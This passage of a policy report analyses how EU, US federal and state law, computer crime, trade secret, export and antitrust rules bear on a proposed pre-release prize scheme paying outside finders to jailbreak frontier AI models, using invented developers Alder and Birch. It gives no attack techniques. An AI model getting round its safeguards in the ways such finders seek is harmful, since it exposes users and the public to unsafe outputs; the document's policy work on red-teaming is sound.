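| Illinois's SB 315 | Hire an auditor every year from 2028 | Not tied to release | The developer | The developer, but never by result |

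### The European Union

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, adds that developers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market, and that testing may be internal or external "as appropriate". Alder, the invented developer, could therefore do all of its testing with its own staff.

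The code of practice is more demanding but optional, since developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start demanding access to models or ordering recalls. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers who sign the code to a full risk assessment before release, and to holding the model back if they judge the risk unacceptable. An appendix also commits them to having independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or they can't find a qualified evaluator. A standing organiser with a pool of vetted finders would make it much harder for developers to justify skipping the evaluation for lack of evaluators.

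Bug bounties appear in the chapter only as one of 11 examples of ways to monitor a model after release. But it gives outsiders strong protections at that stage. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic's bounty terms, by contrast, let the company keep a repaired jailbreak secret indefinitely. An evaluator who uses a finding to threaten the developer loses the chapter's protection, which would also discourage the blackmail that a prize scheme invites.

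Moving these protections to the weeks before launch would give Europe much of what a prize scheme needs. One clause would have to change because it bars developers from training on evaluators' inputs without permission, and developers usually need those inputs to fix the model. Evaluators could give permission as a condition of receiving the prize.

The experts who drafted the chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, which would put the first review in 2027. They assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the Act's threshold for computing power. Requiring prizes for all of those models would spread the few skilled finders very thinly, so the requirement should apply only to the few most capable models.

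### The US federal government

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access. Developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be some time before public release.

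The framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, as measured by a classified test. It would not cover a model dangerous only because of the biological information it could provide. The order gives agencies no authority to require a licence or approval before release, and it offers testers no prizes. The government does have other ways to stop a model, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed, but those powers don't provide money or rules for searching for weaknesses.

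### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties in the three state laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's law requires little on outside testing, according to an unofficial copy, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties, and must report at release how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. The bill that amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same wording (New York State Senate, 2026).

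New York's original bill would have required outside auditors, and California's advisory group on AI policy recommended them, but neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Requiring developers to fund prizes would take more control away from them than an audit does, so it would probably meet at least as much resistance.

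In July 2026, Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to attack the model. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, could not audit Anthropic. The auditor's pay may not depend on the results, which stops developers from rewarding favourable reports but also means that a bounty can't serve as the audit.

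In its client briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. A prize scheme would draw on many of the same people, so it could run short of validators.

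A developer could turn a bounty into a legal obligation by promising one. If Alder's framework promised a bounty before every major launch, the Illinois auditor would check whether it took place. The state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first failure and $3 million for later ones. But Alder could drop the promise by publishing a new framework with its reasons within 30 days, so this route suits developers that already want a bounty.

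Illinois and New York also charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. If a legislature added prizes to that cost, five developers splitting a $3 million pool equally would pay $600,000 each. The money would reach finders without passing through the developer whose model they attacked. But a developer would pay the same whether its model had one weakness or fifty, so it would lose the incentive to look for them first. A legislature could keep some of that incentive by adding a charge for each confirmed weakness.

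New York's new AI office can make rules, including new reporting requirements. It could probably require developers to publish how many hours outside testers spent and what they found, but the law doesn't clearly let it make developers hire or pay those testers.

Giving finders early access shouldn't trigger the duties that apply at release, because in all three states "deploying" a model does not include giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation. That exception might not cover a rival that used its access mainly to gather information for its own products, which is another reason to limit what rivals can do with an unreleased model.

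### Terms of service and computer crime law

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, and that researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. Developers have since opened bounties that permit the people they admit to test their models. Anyone outside those programmes still depends on the company choosing not to act against them. The law adds to the risk, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work.

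In a prize scheme, the developer's written permission would remove most of this danger by giving the finder authorisation, but only for the developer's own systems. If a finder's AI agent reached somebody else's server during a test, the permission would be no defence, and the June 2026 order makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. A sealed test environment, as in Gray Swan's contests, would protect finders as well as the public.

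Some material is illegal to produce or keep for any reason, above all images of child sexual abuse. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed offers guidance on it. Because no promise from a developer can make such material legal, an organiser should exclude it from the prizes and tell finders what to do if a model starts to produce it, which is to stop and contact a named person.

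Researchers have proposed a general safe harbour for testing outside any programme, and more than 350 people signed an open letter asking for one in March 2024. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend a safe harbour already proposed for social media research, and reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. Longpre and Appel drafted wording that companies could adopt voluntarily, in which a developer promises not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke its published rules. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a promise to protect "good faith" research leaves the researcher to prove good faith.

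A promise not to sue gives limited protection to a finder whose account the developer can close. If finders have six weeks to search, losing access for ten days could harm them more than a legal threat that never reaches court. The EU code is better on this point because it also rules out technical retaliation. A pilot should rule it out too, and let the organiser rather than the developer suspend finders.

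Longpre and Appel also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do much the same job as the third party that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks. The June order creates a similar clearinghouse for ordinary software, which checks vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. Congress or the agencies could extend it to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But the clearinghouse depends on voluntary cooperation, so a developer could stay out.

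Finders from rival companies face an additional restriction when a developer's terms bar customers from building competing products, as Anthropic's do. A pilot with rivals would need a written exception limited to named staff and to testing. Without one, Alder could sue over anything useful that Birch's testers learned about its model.

### Trade secrets and unreleased models

Trade secret law doesn't prevent a developer from showing a model to outsiders. In the US, a company keeps its protection as long as it takes reasonable steps to preserve secrecy, such as using a confidentiality agreement. It is hard, though, to prove afterwards that a rival used what testers saw. Illinois lets developers bar auditors from copying material or taking notes, and require them to work on the developer's premises. Those controls are close to Levermore's secure terminals, so at least one legislature has accepted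 that kind of compromise. For finders, the controls would need to change so that the developer can't watch the search, which it can do when it controls the room.

The state laws also let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If a prize scheme relied on those reports, the public would see only what the developer chose to leave in and a short description of what it removed. The organiser should therefore publish its own count of weaknesses found and hours spent searching, which would reveal little sensitive information.

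Export rules could restrict who takes part. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens inside the US. Whether this applies to a finder who only types questions and reads answers depends on what the government controls and how. Handing over the model's files would be far riskier than letting someone use it through a terminal. Public contests draw good finders from many countries, including Gray Swan's Melbourne lawyer. If an organiser had to get a licence for each foreign finder, it could lose most of a six-week window. It should settle the question with the Commerce Department well before the search opens.

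### Antitrust

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and similar deals outright, but weigh the good and bad effects of most other cooperation. When Birch tests Alder's model and reports the results, neither company has agreed to sell less or charge more, so the testing itself is probably lawful. The companies would risk breaking the law if they used their meetings to swap launch dates and prices, or agreed that nobody would release a model until all of them were satisfied with it.

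The same delay can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who orders it. If five developers agreed to hold back any model that failed a test, they would be jointly limiting what customers can buy. If a regulator ordered the delay under a statute, the companies would only be obeying the law. This protection might not hold if the regulator let developers run the process. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by practising dentists was not immune from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it. The board had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. A panel of rival developers with power over one another's launches would be open to the same objection.

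In a lawsuit on September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers alleged that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim is only an allegation, and it concerns the pace of development, not testing. But a prize scheme would sometimes delay a product that subscribers were waiting for, so the companies' lawyers are probably aware that it could prompt similar claims.

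AI companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

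The Justice Department could give guidance quickly through an existing procedure, in which companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. But its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue. Only Congress can remove that risk, which is the best argument for an exemption. Congress has reduced antitrust risk before without granting full immunity. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the effects of joint research instead of condemning it outright, and partners who notify the government face claims for the actual loss instead of three times as much. It is unclear whether attacking a competitor's finished model counts as joint research.

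The main argument against an exemption is that companies would use it as cover, as drug makers hid payments for delay in ordinary-looking service contracts. That risk seems serious for any exemption that covers "safety cooperation" in general. A safer exemption would protect only reports and discussions that go through the organiser. Any agreement between developers about launch dates, prices or how hard to search would still be subject to the normal law. A pilot with only independent finders would avoid most of the problem and need no exemption.

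### The least new law that would allow a pilot

A voluntary pilot in the US may need no new statute. A developer could join the executive order's framework, agree with the government to treat the organiser and its finders as trusted partners, and authorise the testing in writing. An agency could fund the prizes from its budget under the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which lets federal agencies run prize competitions. Only US citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the US can win money under that law, so the Melbourne lawyer could not. The pilot would also cover only models with strong hacking abilities, and the developer could withdraw if the results were embarrassing.

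A small amendment to defence law would give a pilot a firmer legal basis. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a bug bounty for the AI models it was building into its operations, but only for security flaws. Klyman and colleagues drafted wording that would extend the bounty to "unsafe model behaviors". Their draft would also have the Pentagon write its contracts, where appropriate, to allow the bounty, so that the terms of service of any developer that wanted to sell to it would not prevent the testing.

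Neither the existing programme nor the draft mentions unreleased models. Congress could add a phrase covering versions that a contractor plans to release. The Pentagon, which has run bounties since 2016, would then have the authority to run one before release and the bargaining power to obtain access. Taxpayers would fund the prizes, and the programme wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the Pentagon. Rivals could join later, once the Justice Department had reviewed the plan and the developers had waived their bans on use by competitors.
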